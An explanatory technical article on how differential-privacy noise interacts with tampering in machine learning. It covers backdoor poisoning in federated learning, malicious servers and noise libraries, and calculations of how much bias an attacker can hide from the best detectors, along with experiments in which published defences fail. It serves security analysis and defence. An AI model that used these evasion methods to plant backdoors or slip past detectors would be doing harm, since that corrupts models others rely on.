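# Differential privacy noise as cover for tampering with machine learning: what it can hide, what it limits, and how to analyse privacy and security together

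## What is differential privacy, and where can an attacker stand?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing results from personal data while revealing very little about any one person. A program meets it by adding enough random noise that its output would look much the same with or without a given person's record. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Engineers also use it to train machine-learning models, so that a finished model does not reveal the records it was trained on.

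Noise that blurs one person's contribution can also blur an attacker's. *Security vs. privacy* (Giraldo, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2017), presented at a control-engineering conference, raised the concern that someone who feeds false data into a system may be able to mask it with the privacy noise. Until then, researchers had studied privacy and data integrity separately, as Cardenas remarked of sensor networks and control systems in *Security vs Privacy in Cyber-Physical Systems*. How far the concern applies to machine learning depends a good deal on what the attacker controls. To see why, one needs to know where the noise comes from and what it guarantees.

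### The definition, and a noisy count

Take two databases that are identical except that one holds a single record the other lacks. Call them D and D′, and let M be a randomised program that turns a database into an output. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.5 the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so an outcome that had a 10 percent chance without your record has at most about a 16.5 percent chance with it, plus δ. The δ term allows for a small probability that the bound fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy, but the values used in practice vary enormously. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025),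 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, give ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US Census release. At that value e^ε exceeds 300 million, so there is almost no formal guarantee. Practitioners often accept such values because ε describes the worst case and a smaller budget would reduce accuracy too much.

How much noise a given ε requires depends on sensitivity, the most that one record can change the quantity in question. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its 1,000 patients have diabetes, and the true number is 130. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation

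σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

a formula that holds for ε below 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ comes to about 9.7. The hospital might publish 137, or 121, and about 95 percent of the time the published figure will lie within 19 of the truth. One patient's presence moves the centre of the bell curve by a tenth of a standard deviation, which nobody can reliably notice in a single release. At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation would be 48, and the count would be of little use. The formula errs on the cautious side. Sun and He (2025), in *GPM*, use a tighter one that also covers large ε, and by their formula the hospital's noise earns an ε of about 0.45.

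Two properties of the definition matter for what follows. Privacy losses accumulate (composition), so publishing ten noisy counts uses more of the privacy budget than publishing one. Later processing of the output (post-processing) cannot undo the guarantee unless it uses the data again.

### How a model trains under differential privacy

For each training example, ordinary training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to match. A gradient has no natural maximum length, so one strange record could have an unlimited effect, which no finite amount of noise could hide. Clipping solves this by shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed bound C to length C. DP-SGD builds on clipping. Abadi and colleagues introduced the algorithm in this form, and Vassilev and colleagues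 describe it as the most widely used private training algorithm. One step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

1. Sample a batch. The program picks each of the N training examples independently with probability L/N, which gives about L examples.
2. Clip each gradient. It computes the gradient g of every example separately and replaces it by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 stays as it was.
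3. Sum the clipped gradients. One example can now change this sum by no more than C.
4. Add noise. Every coordinate of the sum receives Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is C times a chosen noise multiplier.
5. Update the model. The program divides by L, multiplies by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

Training repeats this step thousands of times, and an accounting procedure adds up the privacy loss. More careful accounting can support a much stronger privacy guarantee for the same noise. For 10,000 steps with batches of 1 percent of the data, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues calculated ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. Their guarantee assumes an adversary who knows the full training procedure and can inspect the finished parameters.

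### Training across many devices

In federated learning, the data stay with the participants, or clients, such as phones or hospitals. A server sends the current model to a selection of clients. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends it back, and the server combines the updates into a new model. Keeping the data local does not by itself make them private, because the updates carry enough information for a server to reconstruct training examples (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023, *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*). Somebody therefore has to add noise, and there are three usual arrangements.

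With central noise, a trusted server collects exact contributions and adds noise once. With local noise, each participant adds enough noise to protect their own contribution before sending it. Distributed noise is a compromise in which each participant adds a small share, and only the combined noise is enough to protect them. To see how much these differ, suppose each of the 1,000 patients in the hospital's count submits a 1 or a 0, and the target is the same ε = 0.5.

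| Arrangement | Standard deviation of each patient's noise | Standard deviation of the noise in the total | Who can see near-exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | 9.7 | the server |
| Local | 9.7 | 306 | nobody |
| Distributed | 0.31 | 9.7 | nobody, provided the server sees only the total |

Local noise swamps a true count of 130. As NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains, local noise suits only queries with a very strong signal. Apple's emoji statistics, for example, are usable for little beyond the most popular emojis. Distributed noise keeps the accuracy of the central arrangement but needs secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the contributions to the server. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which describes a system for answering statistical queries without a trusted party, notes that such protocols typically ensure confidentiality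 but not correctness. This matters for tampering because a client can submit nonsense values and the protocol will add them to the sum.

### Poisoning, and two families of defence

Poisoning means corrupting training data or updates to change the resulting model. Some poisoners want to make the model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally except on inputs with a trigger chosen by the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 experiment in which researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the new label, so it misclassified any image with the patch.

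One family of defences, outlier detection, discards contributions unlike the rest. The other, robust aggregation, combines contributions by a rule that gives extreme values little weight. If five clients submit 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for some parameter, the mean is 10.8 and the median is 1.0, so the fifth client has little effect if the server takes medians. The two families overlap. Krum, a well-known rule, measures the distances between all pairs of updates and drops those farthest from the others. This is essentially outlier detection, though Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) class it as robust aggregation in *Your Privacy My Cloak*.

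Either way, the defence relies on honest updates resembling one another, and privacy noise spreads them out. This affects honest clients too. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, suspected that noise makes honest but unusual updates look malicious, so that a robust rule suppresses them. They trained a network-intrusion detector across ten clients with DP-SGD, combining updates by their coordinate-by-coordinate median. F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 0.95 without privacy to 0.74 at ε = 1. The detection rate for the worst-detected category of intrusion, as a share of the rate for the best-detected one, fell from 75 percent to about 20 percent. These results fit the suspicion but do not establish it. Every run used the median, so the noise alone may account for the drop, and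 the rarest category had only five examples.

### An attacker who only contributes data

The weakest attacker can add records to the dataset but cannot change the clipping or the noise. Everyone else keeps the full privacy guarantee, because the definition covers every pair of databases that differ in one record, including pairs in which the attacker wrote all the other records. Abadi and colleagues state that they allow for such an attacker.

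Suppose somebody registers 200 fictitious diabetics at the hospital. The published count will now be wrong, at around 330, but an honest patient still moves it by at most 1, under noise of 9.7, and is exactly as private as before. Differential privacy also restricts the attacker, since a single fictitious record can shift the result no further than a genuine one can. However, this restriction loosens as the number of records grows (this is group privacy), so 200 fictitious records together can distort the count substantially.

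### A client that controls its own update and noise

An attacker who has taken over a participating device can skip the clipping, leave out the noise, or send any update at all. Which protections remain depends on who clips the updates and adds the noise. If the server does both, the privacy guarantee for honest participants still holds, and the attacker's influence is still capped. If each participant adds local noise instead, each honest participant's own noise still protects them, and an attacker who leaves it out exposes only their own data. But the attacker's influence is no longer capped, because the cap depended on the client clipping its own update.

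Distributed noise is the fragile case because participants rely on one another to add their shares. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) gives the example of half the clients adding no noise, which halves the variance of the total noise. In the hospital's count, the standard deviation would drop from 9.7 to 6.9, and ε would rise from 0.5 to about 0.7. The paper's protocol assumes an honest majority and offers only the weaker guarantee.

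Alternatively, honest clients can add extra noise in advance. *DP-Hype* (2025), a protocol by which clients jointly choose training settings, does this and treats the effect of individual malicious clients as negligible once there are many participants. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) warns that the extra noise grows quickly with the number of malicious clients. I think both are right if they are read as describing different numbers of malicious clients.

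 Covering one cheat among 1,000 clients takes about 0.1 percent more variance from each of the others, while covering 500 takes twice as much.

### The server, or the organisation that runs training

Central noise gives no protection against the server itself, because the server holds the exact data. NIST likewise points out that differential privacy protects the program's output, which a hacker who breaks into the machine does not need.

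Boenisch and colleagues showed that distributed noise with secure aggregation does not remove the need for trust, although it is meant to. In federated learning the server usually decides who takes part in each round, so it can group one real user with devices it controls, whose contributions it already knows. The cryptography works as designed and reveals only a sum, but that sum now amounts to one person's update with one person's small share of noise. In the hospital's count, that share has a standard deviation of 0.31. A server that guessed "diabetic" whenever the sum was above one half would be right about 95 percent of the time, and by Sun and He's formula the patient's ε would be about 19.

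Boenisch and colleagues reconstructed images and text this way. They make the strong assumption that a server could plant devices, though they cite a research project in which Google's researchers added 189 artificial devices to the training of the Gboard keyboard. *DP-Hype* names tampering with the secure summation as the only way for a malicious server to break privacy, which is too optimistic when the server picks the participants. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that users should take part only if they trust the server or add full local noise themselves.

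Differential privacy does not stop the server from tampering with the model. Because of the post-processing property, an operator could train a model with differential privacy, then use public data to plant a backdoor in it, and still truthfully report the original ε. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) examines a federated question-answering system in which the server reconstructs information from clients' updates and uses it to build a backdoor. Very light noise combined with secure aggregation did not prevent this. Much heavier noise destabilised training, and the paper does not call the level it used a practical privacy defence. The experiment therefore does not show what noise at a meaningful ε would do.

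### The supplier of the noise-generating software

Few organisations write their own noise generator. Vassilev and colleagues include control of source code, specifically that of the random number generator, among an attacker's possible capabilities. Honest mistakes in the generator can also weaken privacy. Sun and He cite attacks on rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic that could tell, more than 92 percent of the time, which of two neighbouring databases had produced an output.

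Their own paper concerns deliberate sabotage. They construct a substitute for Gaussian noise that is computationally indistinguishable from it without a secret key. The substitute protects privacy as well as real Gaussian noise against anyone who lacks the key and is limited to feasible computation, but its guarantee against the key holder can be arbitrarily weak. Adding noise locally does not prevent this attack, since a participant who uses a sabotaged library is no better protected than a server that does. A company that runs the server and also writes the app on participants' phones occupies both positions.

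### Whether the noise is real, whether it weakens, whether it hides

The supplier's attack raises the question of whether the noise is real. Poisoning experiments cannot answer this because they assume the noise generator works correctly. They address whether noise weakens a malicious change and whether it hides one, two questions that discussions of differential privacy as a defence often treat as the same.

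To separate these effects, Li and colleagues compared two kinds of malicious client. The first kind clipped their updates and added noise as honest clients do, which an attacker must do if they cannot alter the privacy software on the device. Their backdoor was much weaker, and the defences had trouble telling their updates from honest ones. The second kind skipped the noise. Their backdoor was strong, and their updates stood out from honest ones. So a weak backdoor in the final model is not evidence that a detector caught anything, and a malicious update that evades the detector may have had little effect.

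The original worry was that privacy noise could hide an attack, which is easiest to see outside machine learning. *Security Versus Privacy* (2020), a mathematical study of an adversary who biases a server's answers, finds a general trade-off in which more privacy means a weaker security guarantee. *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy*, by Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues, gives a simple case. A sensor counts cars on a stretch of road, and a monitor raises an alarm if two successive readings differ by more than c, the largest difference possible under normal conditions. An attacker who wants to fake a traffic jam can then add at most c per reading, so with c = 10 the count can climb by 200 over 20 readings. Privacy noise makes successive readings vary more, so to keep false alarms down to 1 percent the operator raises the threshold to, say, 1.1c. The attacker can now add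 about 220. The attacker can also exceed the threshold occasionally without arousing suspicion, because the monitor already raises some false alarms.

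## How large a change can the noise hide?

In the car-counting example, the attacker could hide a larger change because the operator had to loosen a simple threshold. A better detector might have limited the attacker to a smaller change. To find out how much noise can hide from the best possible detector, we can treat detection as a hypothesis test that classifies each published value as honest or tampered with. The false alarm rate is the share of honest releases that are flagged, and the detection rate is the share of tampered releases that are flagged. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags every release catches every attack but also flags every honest release.

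### Differential privacy is already a limit on detectors

Let D be the hospital's true database and D′ the same database with one fictitious patient added. The detector sees only the noisy output and rings whenever that output falls in some set S. Its false alarm rate α is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], and its detection rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The definition of differential privacy holds whichever database comes first, so

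detection rate ≤ e^ε · α + δ.

The limit holds however the detector chooses S, so it applies equally to a fixed threshold and to a neural network with unlimited computing power. *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008) proved this limit for δ = 0 by working out what the most powerful test could achieve at a given false alarm rate. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) showed that limits of this kind on false alarms and missed detections are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy.

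At ε = 0.5, a detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate can catch one fictitious patient at most 8.2 percent of the time. Gaussian noise does not allow even that much. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes its exact trade-off, which Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, express as

detection rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + Δ/σ),

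where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Δ is the sensitivity. For the hospital's count, with σ = 9.7, this comes to 6.2 percent.

These low rates are unavoidable. A detector that could spot one fictitious patient in the noisy count could also spot one real patient, which differential privacy rules out. The limit does not apply to a detector that can inspect the records before the noise is added, and it weakens when the attacker changes many records.

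Repeated releases make tampering easier to detect. Under the composition rule that Terada and colleagues set out, T Gaussian releases are equivalent to a single test in which Δ/σ is √T times as large. If the hospital published 100 counts with fresh noise, all including the same fictitious patient, the best detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate would catch the forgery 27 percent of the time. With 400 counts, the detection rate would rise to 66 percent, but the hospital would also have used far more of its privacy budget.

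The 2020 census's privacy guarantee is weak, but stronger than its published ε of 19.61 suggests. Taken alone, that figure offers almost no guarantee. The Census Bureau got it by converting a more informative guarantee into a single pair (ε, δ), which greatly understates the protection. Terada and colleagues analysed the original guarantee and found that, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it restricts detectors as tightly as ε = 4.25 would, which works out to a detection rate of at most about 70 percent. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the limit is about 95 percent.

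### The worst-case attack

An attacker who adds one record can move the hospital's count by only 1. Giraldo and colleagues, in the 2020 paper behind the car-counting example, considered a more powerful attacker who replaces the noisy output itself, perhaps by intercepting it on its way to the recipient or by controlling the sensor that produces it. This attacker knows the true value and the noise distribution, and wants to push the average reported value as far as possible without being detected.

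Write f₀ for the distribution of honest outputs and fₐ for the distribution of tampered ones. Giraldo and colleagues measure how conspicuous the attack is by the KL divergence,

KL(fₐ‖f₀) = ∫ fₐ(y) · ln(fₐ(y)/f₀(y)) dy,

which is the average amount of evidence that one tampered value provides against the attacker. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. A theorem called Stein's lemma connects it to detection. If a test holds one of its two error rates fixed while it collects n independent samples, the other error rate can fall roughly as e^(−n·KL) and no faster. The attacker therefore maximises the average of fₐ while keeping the divergence at or below some limit γ. A cautious attacker picks a small γ.

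For any noise distribution, the best attack is

fₐ(y) = f₀(y) · e^(y/κ) / ∫ f₀(r) · e^(r/κ) dr,

with κ set so that the divergence equals γ. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The attacker multiplies the probability of each value by a factor that grows exponentially with the value, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The evidence ln(fₐ/f₀) then rises in a straight line as y rises, so an extra unit of bias costs the same amount of evidence wherever the attacker adds it. Under any other shape, the attacker could gain by moving probability from expensive values to cheap ones.

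Tilting a Gaussian distribution moves its centre and leaves its width alone. A shift of size a has a divergence of a²/(2σ²), and setting this equal to γ gives

hidden bias = √(2γ) · σ.

Laplace noise, the other common choice, has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially, with a scale of sensitivity/ε. Tilting makes the tail longer on the side the attacker favours.

Ünsal and Önen (2021), in *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms*, object that KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions and that Giraldo and colleagues used the wrong order. An operator who fixes the false alarm rate should use KL(f₀‖fₐ). The objection is correct but makes little practical difference, since the two orders agree for Gaussian noise, and KL(f₀‖fₐ) is 0.091 for a tilted Laplace distribution with γ = 0.1.

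### A worked example

The numbers in this example are calculated from the published formulas and do not appear in the papers. The hospital's count again has sensitivity 1 and δ = 0.00001, and the attacker accepts γ = 0.1. With Gaussian noise, this attacker shifts the count by 0.45σ. A detector with 5 percent false alarms would catch a single altered release about 12 percent of the time, and one with 1 percent false alarms would catch it about 3 percent of the time. At ε = 0.5, σ is about 9.7 and the shift is about 4.3 patients, and halving ε to 0.25 doubles both.

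Operators usually start from a false alarm rate instead of a value of γ, and Ünsal and Önen derived thresholds in that form. For Laplace noise with sensitivity s, a detector that knows which way the attacker will push should ring when the noise appears to exceed (s/ε) · ln(1/(2α)), provided α is below one half. (Their theorem prints its two cases the wrong way round, and this version follows from the proof.) A detector that must watch both directions needs thresholds at ±(s/ε) · ln(1/α), which lie further out, so it misses more. Their follow-up on Gaussian noise, Ünsal and Önen (2022), in *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism*, shows that a shift Δμ keeps the detection rate at or below p as long as

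Δμ ≤ (Q⁻¹(α) − Q⁻¹(p)) · σ,

where Q⁻¹(x) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability x. The last two columns of the table apply these results to a detector that knows the direction of the push and has 5 percent false alarms.

| Noise | ε | Standard deviation | Hidden bias at γ = 0.1 | Shift with a 10% detection rate | Shift with a 50% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
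| Laplace | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Laplace | 0.25 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 15.9 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 19.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 31.9 |

For a single count, Laplace noise leaves the attacker only 30 to 40 percent as much room as Gaussian noise does, because less of it is needed for the same ε. It also reaches the general limit exactly, with a detection rate of 8.2 percent for one extra patient at ε = 0.5. When ε is very small, detection is nearly hopeless under either kind of noise. In Ünsal and Önen's calculations for Laplace noise, the test at ε = 0.015 was close to random guessing. The advantage of Laplace noise disappears for long lists of numbers, because the sensitivity that sets its scale adds up across all of them. Giraldo and colleagues thought Gaussian noise was probably the better choice for 27 traffic sensors, and DP-SGD uses it for the millions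 of coordinates in a gradient.

Suppose the hospital publishes a count every week and the attacker tampers with each one. *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage* (Ünsal, 2024) notes that KL divergence adds up over independent releases. An attacker limited to a total divergence of γ can therefore use γ/T on each of T releases. The bias per release falls to σ√(2γ/T), while the accumulated bias grows to σ√(2γT). Over 100 releases at ε = 0.5 each, the bias is 0.43 patients per release and 43 in total.

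This calculation keeps σ fixed, so the patients' total privacy loss grows with every release. To keep the total loss from 100 releases no higher than from one, the hospital would need to add ten times as much noise to each. An attacker who tampers with every release could then hide a bias of 4.3 patients in each, or 433 in total, which is ten times the total with σ fixed.

An attacker who does not divide γ among the releases can still go undetected for a while. Ünsal proposes measuring conspicuousness by Chernoff information, which describes how fast a detector can reduce the average of its false-alarm and miss rates as releases accumulate. For a shift in Gaussian noise, it is a quarter of the KL divergence. If the attacker added 4.3 patients to every release, a detector that weighted the two errors equally would still be wrong about 8 percent of the time after 40 releases.

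### The best detector

The operator's one advantage is knowing the noise distribution exactly, having chosen it. If the operator also knew the attack distribution, the best test would be the likelihood-ratio test, which raises an alarm when ln(f₁(y)/f₀(y)) passes a threshold. Here f₀ is the distribution of y without an attack, and f₁ is the distribution the operator expects under attack. But the operator has to commit to f₁ first, and a well-informed attacker can then choose a different distribution.

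Giraldo and colleagues proved that the operator should expect the tilted distribution. The likelihood ratio is then a straight line in y, so the average evidence that an attack produces depends only on the attack's average value of y. An attacker who must keep the average evidence below γ cannot achieve more bias than the tilted distribution does, whatever distribution they choose. The operator has no better test against the tilted distribution than its likelihood ratio. Neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a saddle point. Attackers who know less about the system do worse.

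An attacker can still obtain a bias of √(2γ) · σ against the best detector, which removes only the extra bias that a poor detector would have allowed. The test also needs the true value, which is the centre of f₀. Someone who receives only the noisy count must use a prediction of that value instead, and errors in the prediction let the attacker hide more bias.

For a stream of readings, the operator can use a detector that adds up the evidence from each reading. It raises an alarm if the total crosses an upper limit, clears the stream if the total crosses a lower one, and otherwise keeps collecting. With Gaussian noise, an attacker who wants to keep the detector undecided for four times as long on average has to halve the bias in each reading.

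### Fake traffic jams and electricity prices

Giraldo and colleagues tested the attack on recorded data from 27 traffic sensors along Interstate 880 in California. A control centre estimates traffic density by predicting each sensor reading and then correcting the prediction towards the reported value. The usual detector raises an alarm when a reading is too far from its prediction, and it checks each reading separately. The attacker reports a value slightly above each prediction. Each report raises the estimate, and the next prediction starts from that higher estimate.

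In the main experiment, the attacker controlled 15 sensors for two hours around midday, when traffic was flowing freely. The operator accepted a false alarm rate of 2 percent. Without privacy noise, the attack raised the estimated density by 2.37 vehicles per mile per lane. With Gaussian noise at ε = 0.4, it raised the estimate by 38.3, about sixteen times as much. Congestion on this road begins at about 30, so the control centre would have seen a traffic jam that did not exist. At one sensor, the false jam appeared in less than an hour. When the operator used the likelihood-ratio detector with the same noise, the attacker could fake only slight congestion.

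The factor of sixteen may not hold for other systems. The noise on each reading had a standard deviation of 1,406 vehicles per hour per lane, while a lane at the edge of congestion carries about 1,950. The control centre's estimates remain usable because it smooths over many readings, but the usual detector does not combine readings. The paper also appears to misreport the privacy level. By its formula, ε = 0.4 requires a standard deviation of about 2,240, and the noise used corresponds to an ε of about 0.64. Noise at a true ε of 0.4 would have hidden larger changes.

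The second case is a simulated electricity market with 1,405 households. A controller uses smart meter readings to adjust the price and keep demand equal to supply. Each meter adds a small random amount to its reading, and these amounts add up to Laplace noise. The attacker starts falsifying the data after eight days. Without privacy noise, the attack had little effect on the balance of supply and demand. At ε = 0.1, with the usual detector and a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caused a large mismatch. The likelihood-ratio detector reduced the mismatch but did not remove it. In both cases, smaller values of ε allowed more damage.

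### Why the detector matters more in high dimensions

Unlike a count, which is a single number, a model update can contain millions of numbers. The formula √(2γ) · σ assumes that the defender has correctly guessed the attack distribution. For an update, this includes the direction in which the attacker pushes, which someone planting a backdoor is unlikely to reveal. The figures in the rest of this argument are also calculated.

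Suppose an update has d coordinates, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the attacker adds a fixed vector of length a. A defender who knows the vector's direction can measure how far the update extends along it. The noise in that measurement has standard deviation σ no matter how large d is. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the defender detects an added vector of length a = 3.3σ about 95 percent of the time.

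A defender who does not know the direction can check whether the update is too long overall. The squared length of pure noise, in units of σ², averages d and varies from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of √(2d). The attacker's vector adds about (a/σ)² to it. This extra length stays within ordinary variation until (a/σ)² reaches √(2d), or in other words until

a ≈ σ · (2d)^(1/4).

For a million parameters, this is about 37σ. The noise vector is about 1,000σ long, and adding the attacker's vector lengthens it only to about 1,000.7σ, because random noise in so many dimensions is almost always nearly at right angles to any given direction. A length test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would detect such an attack only about a quarter of the time. For the test to detect it 95 percent of the time, the attack would have to be about 68σ long, roughly twenty times the length needed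 for a defender who knows the attack's direction to detect it at the same rate.

A better test cannot close this gap with a single update. *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) studies how many samples a test needs to detect a shift of size a in an unknown direction. With σ = 1, the number is proportional to √d/a², and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A shift of the order of d^(1/4) can therefore escape every test that uses only one sample. The proof in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) shows why. If the attacker draws the shift at random from a Gaussian distribution, the altered vector looks like ordinary noise with slightly larger variance.

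More samples make a shift easier to detect if the shift stays the same. Diakonikolas and colleagues split the samples into two halves, average each half, and take the inner product of the two averages. The independent noise in the two halves tends to cancel, while the common shift does not. With 100 samples, the smallest detectable shift is about a tenth as long as with one. A client who pushes in the same direction every round can therefore be detected from many updates together, even if the shift is too small to detect in any one of them.

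Extra measurements, however, can make an attack harder to detect. *On a Security vs Privacy Trade-off in Interconnected Dynamical Systems* (2020) found that the length test, which engineers call the chi-squared test, can behave counter-intuitively as subsystems share more or better measurements. Each additional coordinate adds its own noise to the total, so the test becomes less sensitive if the attack does not change that coordinate.

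How much of the 37σ an attacker can use in training depends on clipping. With a noise multiplier of 1, clipping limits every update to length σ before noise is added, including the update of an attacker who follows the rule. Even a defender who knew the direction of this attacker's change would catch it only about a quarter of the time in one round, which is consistent with the privacy guarantee. A client who adds the noise locally and skips the clipping could submit a change about 37 times as long as the longest honest update, and a length test would usually miss it.

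All of this assumes that the attacker chooses the shift before seeing the noise. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers an attacker who sees the noise first, as a client who generates their own noise does. This attacker can swap the noise vector for another of the same length that points in a different direction. If the new direction is chosen at random in the right way, the new vector has exactly the same Gaussian distribution as honest noise, so no test on it can detect the swap. The change can be almost twice as long as the noise vector, which for a million parameters is nearly 2,000σ. But the new vector also has the same average as honest noise, so even a change this large does not push the model steadily in any direction.

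### Where model training departs from the theory

The theory assumes that the defender knows the distribution of honest outputs. In federated learning, a server may know exactly how much privacy noise the clients add, but not what their updates looked like before they added it. Honest updates differ because the clients' data differ, and they change as the model learns. An attacker can hide in this natural variation as well as in the noise. Giraldo and colleagues handled the equivalent problem on the road by estimating the total variation from historical readings. A new model has no such history, and the variation at the start of training is a poor guide to the variation at the end. The detector may not know the spread of the privacy noise either. *Privacy and Security Trade-off in Interconnected Systems* (2024) considers both detectors that know it and detectors that do not, since the noise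 can affect both false alarms and detection.

Rounds of training are not independent either. Each client computes its update from the current model, which already contains whatever the attacker contributed earlier. Honest clients' updates may then counteract that contribution, so the accumulated bias grows more slowly than √T. Or the change may reinforce itself, as the false traffic readings did when each raised the next prediction. The formula for accumulated bias assumes independent rounds, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens over a whole training run. The privacy limit on detectors does not require this independence, because the composition rules allow each step to depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

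Where the noise is added also determines who the limits apply to. If the server adds central noise after combining the updates, it can examine each update without noise, so the limits apply only to outsiders who see the finished model.

Biasing a count does damage directly, but biasing a model's parameters does damage only through its effect on the model's behaviour. A shift of 4σ in one direction may install a backdoor, while a shift of 30σ in another may have no noticeable effect. The formulas give the distance an attacker can move an update without being conspicuous, but measuring what the attacker gains by it requires experiments on real models.

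## What have experiments in federated learning found?

Li and colleagues compared malicious clients that add the privacy noise with malicious clients that skip it. They simulated 120 clients, 30 of which took part in each round. One participant in five was malicious, and each run used only one kind of malicious client. Every honest client added its own noise, and ε described the protection of a single training example over the whole run.

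The study reports the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the finished model gives the attacker's chosen answer. It also reports the retention rate, which is the share of submitted updates that a defence keeps, counted separately for malicious and honest clients. Attack success alone can be misleading, because a defence can lower it by discarding most updates from honest and malicious clients alike.

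### Six defences, with and without the noise

Li and colleagues tested six published defences. They helped one of these, Krum, by supplying the true number of malicious clients. Flame groups updates by the angles between them, drops the outliers, then clips the rest and adds a little noise. FreqFed converts each update into frequency components and groups updates by the main ones. MESAS combines six statistical measures, including distance and angle. The other two defences examine how a model behaves. DeepSight compares the models' predictions on auxiliary data, and FLShield has clients test candidate models on their own data and vote on them.

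The table gives results at ε = 1 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Attack success, noise added | Kept: malicious / honest | Attack success, noise skipped | Kept: malicious / honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | – | 99.7 | – |
| DeepSight | 83.5 | 100 / 100 | 13.3 | 4 / 100 |
| Flame | 65.2 | 41 / 56 | 12.8 | 2 / 66 |
| MESAS | 71.2 | 90 / 79 | 96.0 | 73 / 97 |
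| FLShield | 90.6 | 38 / 37 | 48.1 | 37 / 37 |
| Krum | 41.9 | 41 / 56 | 100.0 | 98 / 42 |
| FreqFed | 60.7 | 42 / 56 | 100.0 | 97 / 42 |

When the malicious clients skipped the noise, DeepSight removed nearly all of their updates and kept every honest one. Adding the noise cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.7 percent to 77.3 percent, but DeepSight then kept every update, and the backdoor succeeded as often as it did with no defence.

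Judging by their retention rates, Krum, Flame and FreqFed each kept about 16 of the 30 updates, whichever kind of malicious client they faced. Picking 16 at random would keep, on average, 53 percent of the malicious updates and 53 percent of the honest ones. Against clients that added noise, these three defences kept 41 or 42 percent of the malicious updates and 56 percent of the honest ones, which is only slightly better than chance. Discarding so many honest updates lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary digits from 79 percent with no defence to 65 percent with Krum, 64 with FreqFed and 55 with Flame. Some of the drop in attack success is therefore probably due to the model learning less overall.

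FLShield's figures mean little at this noise level, because accuracy was about 11 percent in both runs and guessing among ten digits gives about 10 percent. The results at ε = 0.5 have the same problem. With no defence, the noise-adding clients reached 99.96 percent attack success, but accuracy was 11.35 percent, exactly what a model scores on MNIST by answering "1" to every image. Such a model would give the attacker's answer with or without the trigger.

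### Why the updates look alike

Most of these defences rely on the directions of updates and the distances between them. The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Li and colleagues found that, without privacy noise, malicious updates lay close together and pointed in similar directions, but were less similar to honest ones. Once all clients added noise, the cosine similarities of all pairs were close to zero. The distances became uniformly large, and those for different kinds of pairs overlapped.

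A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Without noise, two updates with a million parameters and identical useful parts 30σ long have a cosine similarity of 1. Independent noise adds a vector about 1,000σ long to each update, nearly at right angles to both the useful part and the other noise vector, so the similarity falls to about 900/1,000,900, or 0.0009. The similarity between two vectors of pure noise varies around zero by about 0.001. A server could not tell from this pair alone whether the two clients had sent the same update or unrelated ones.

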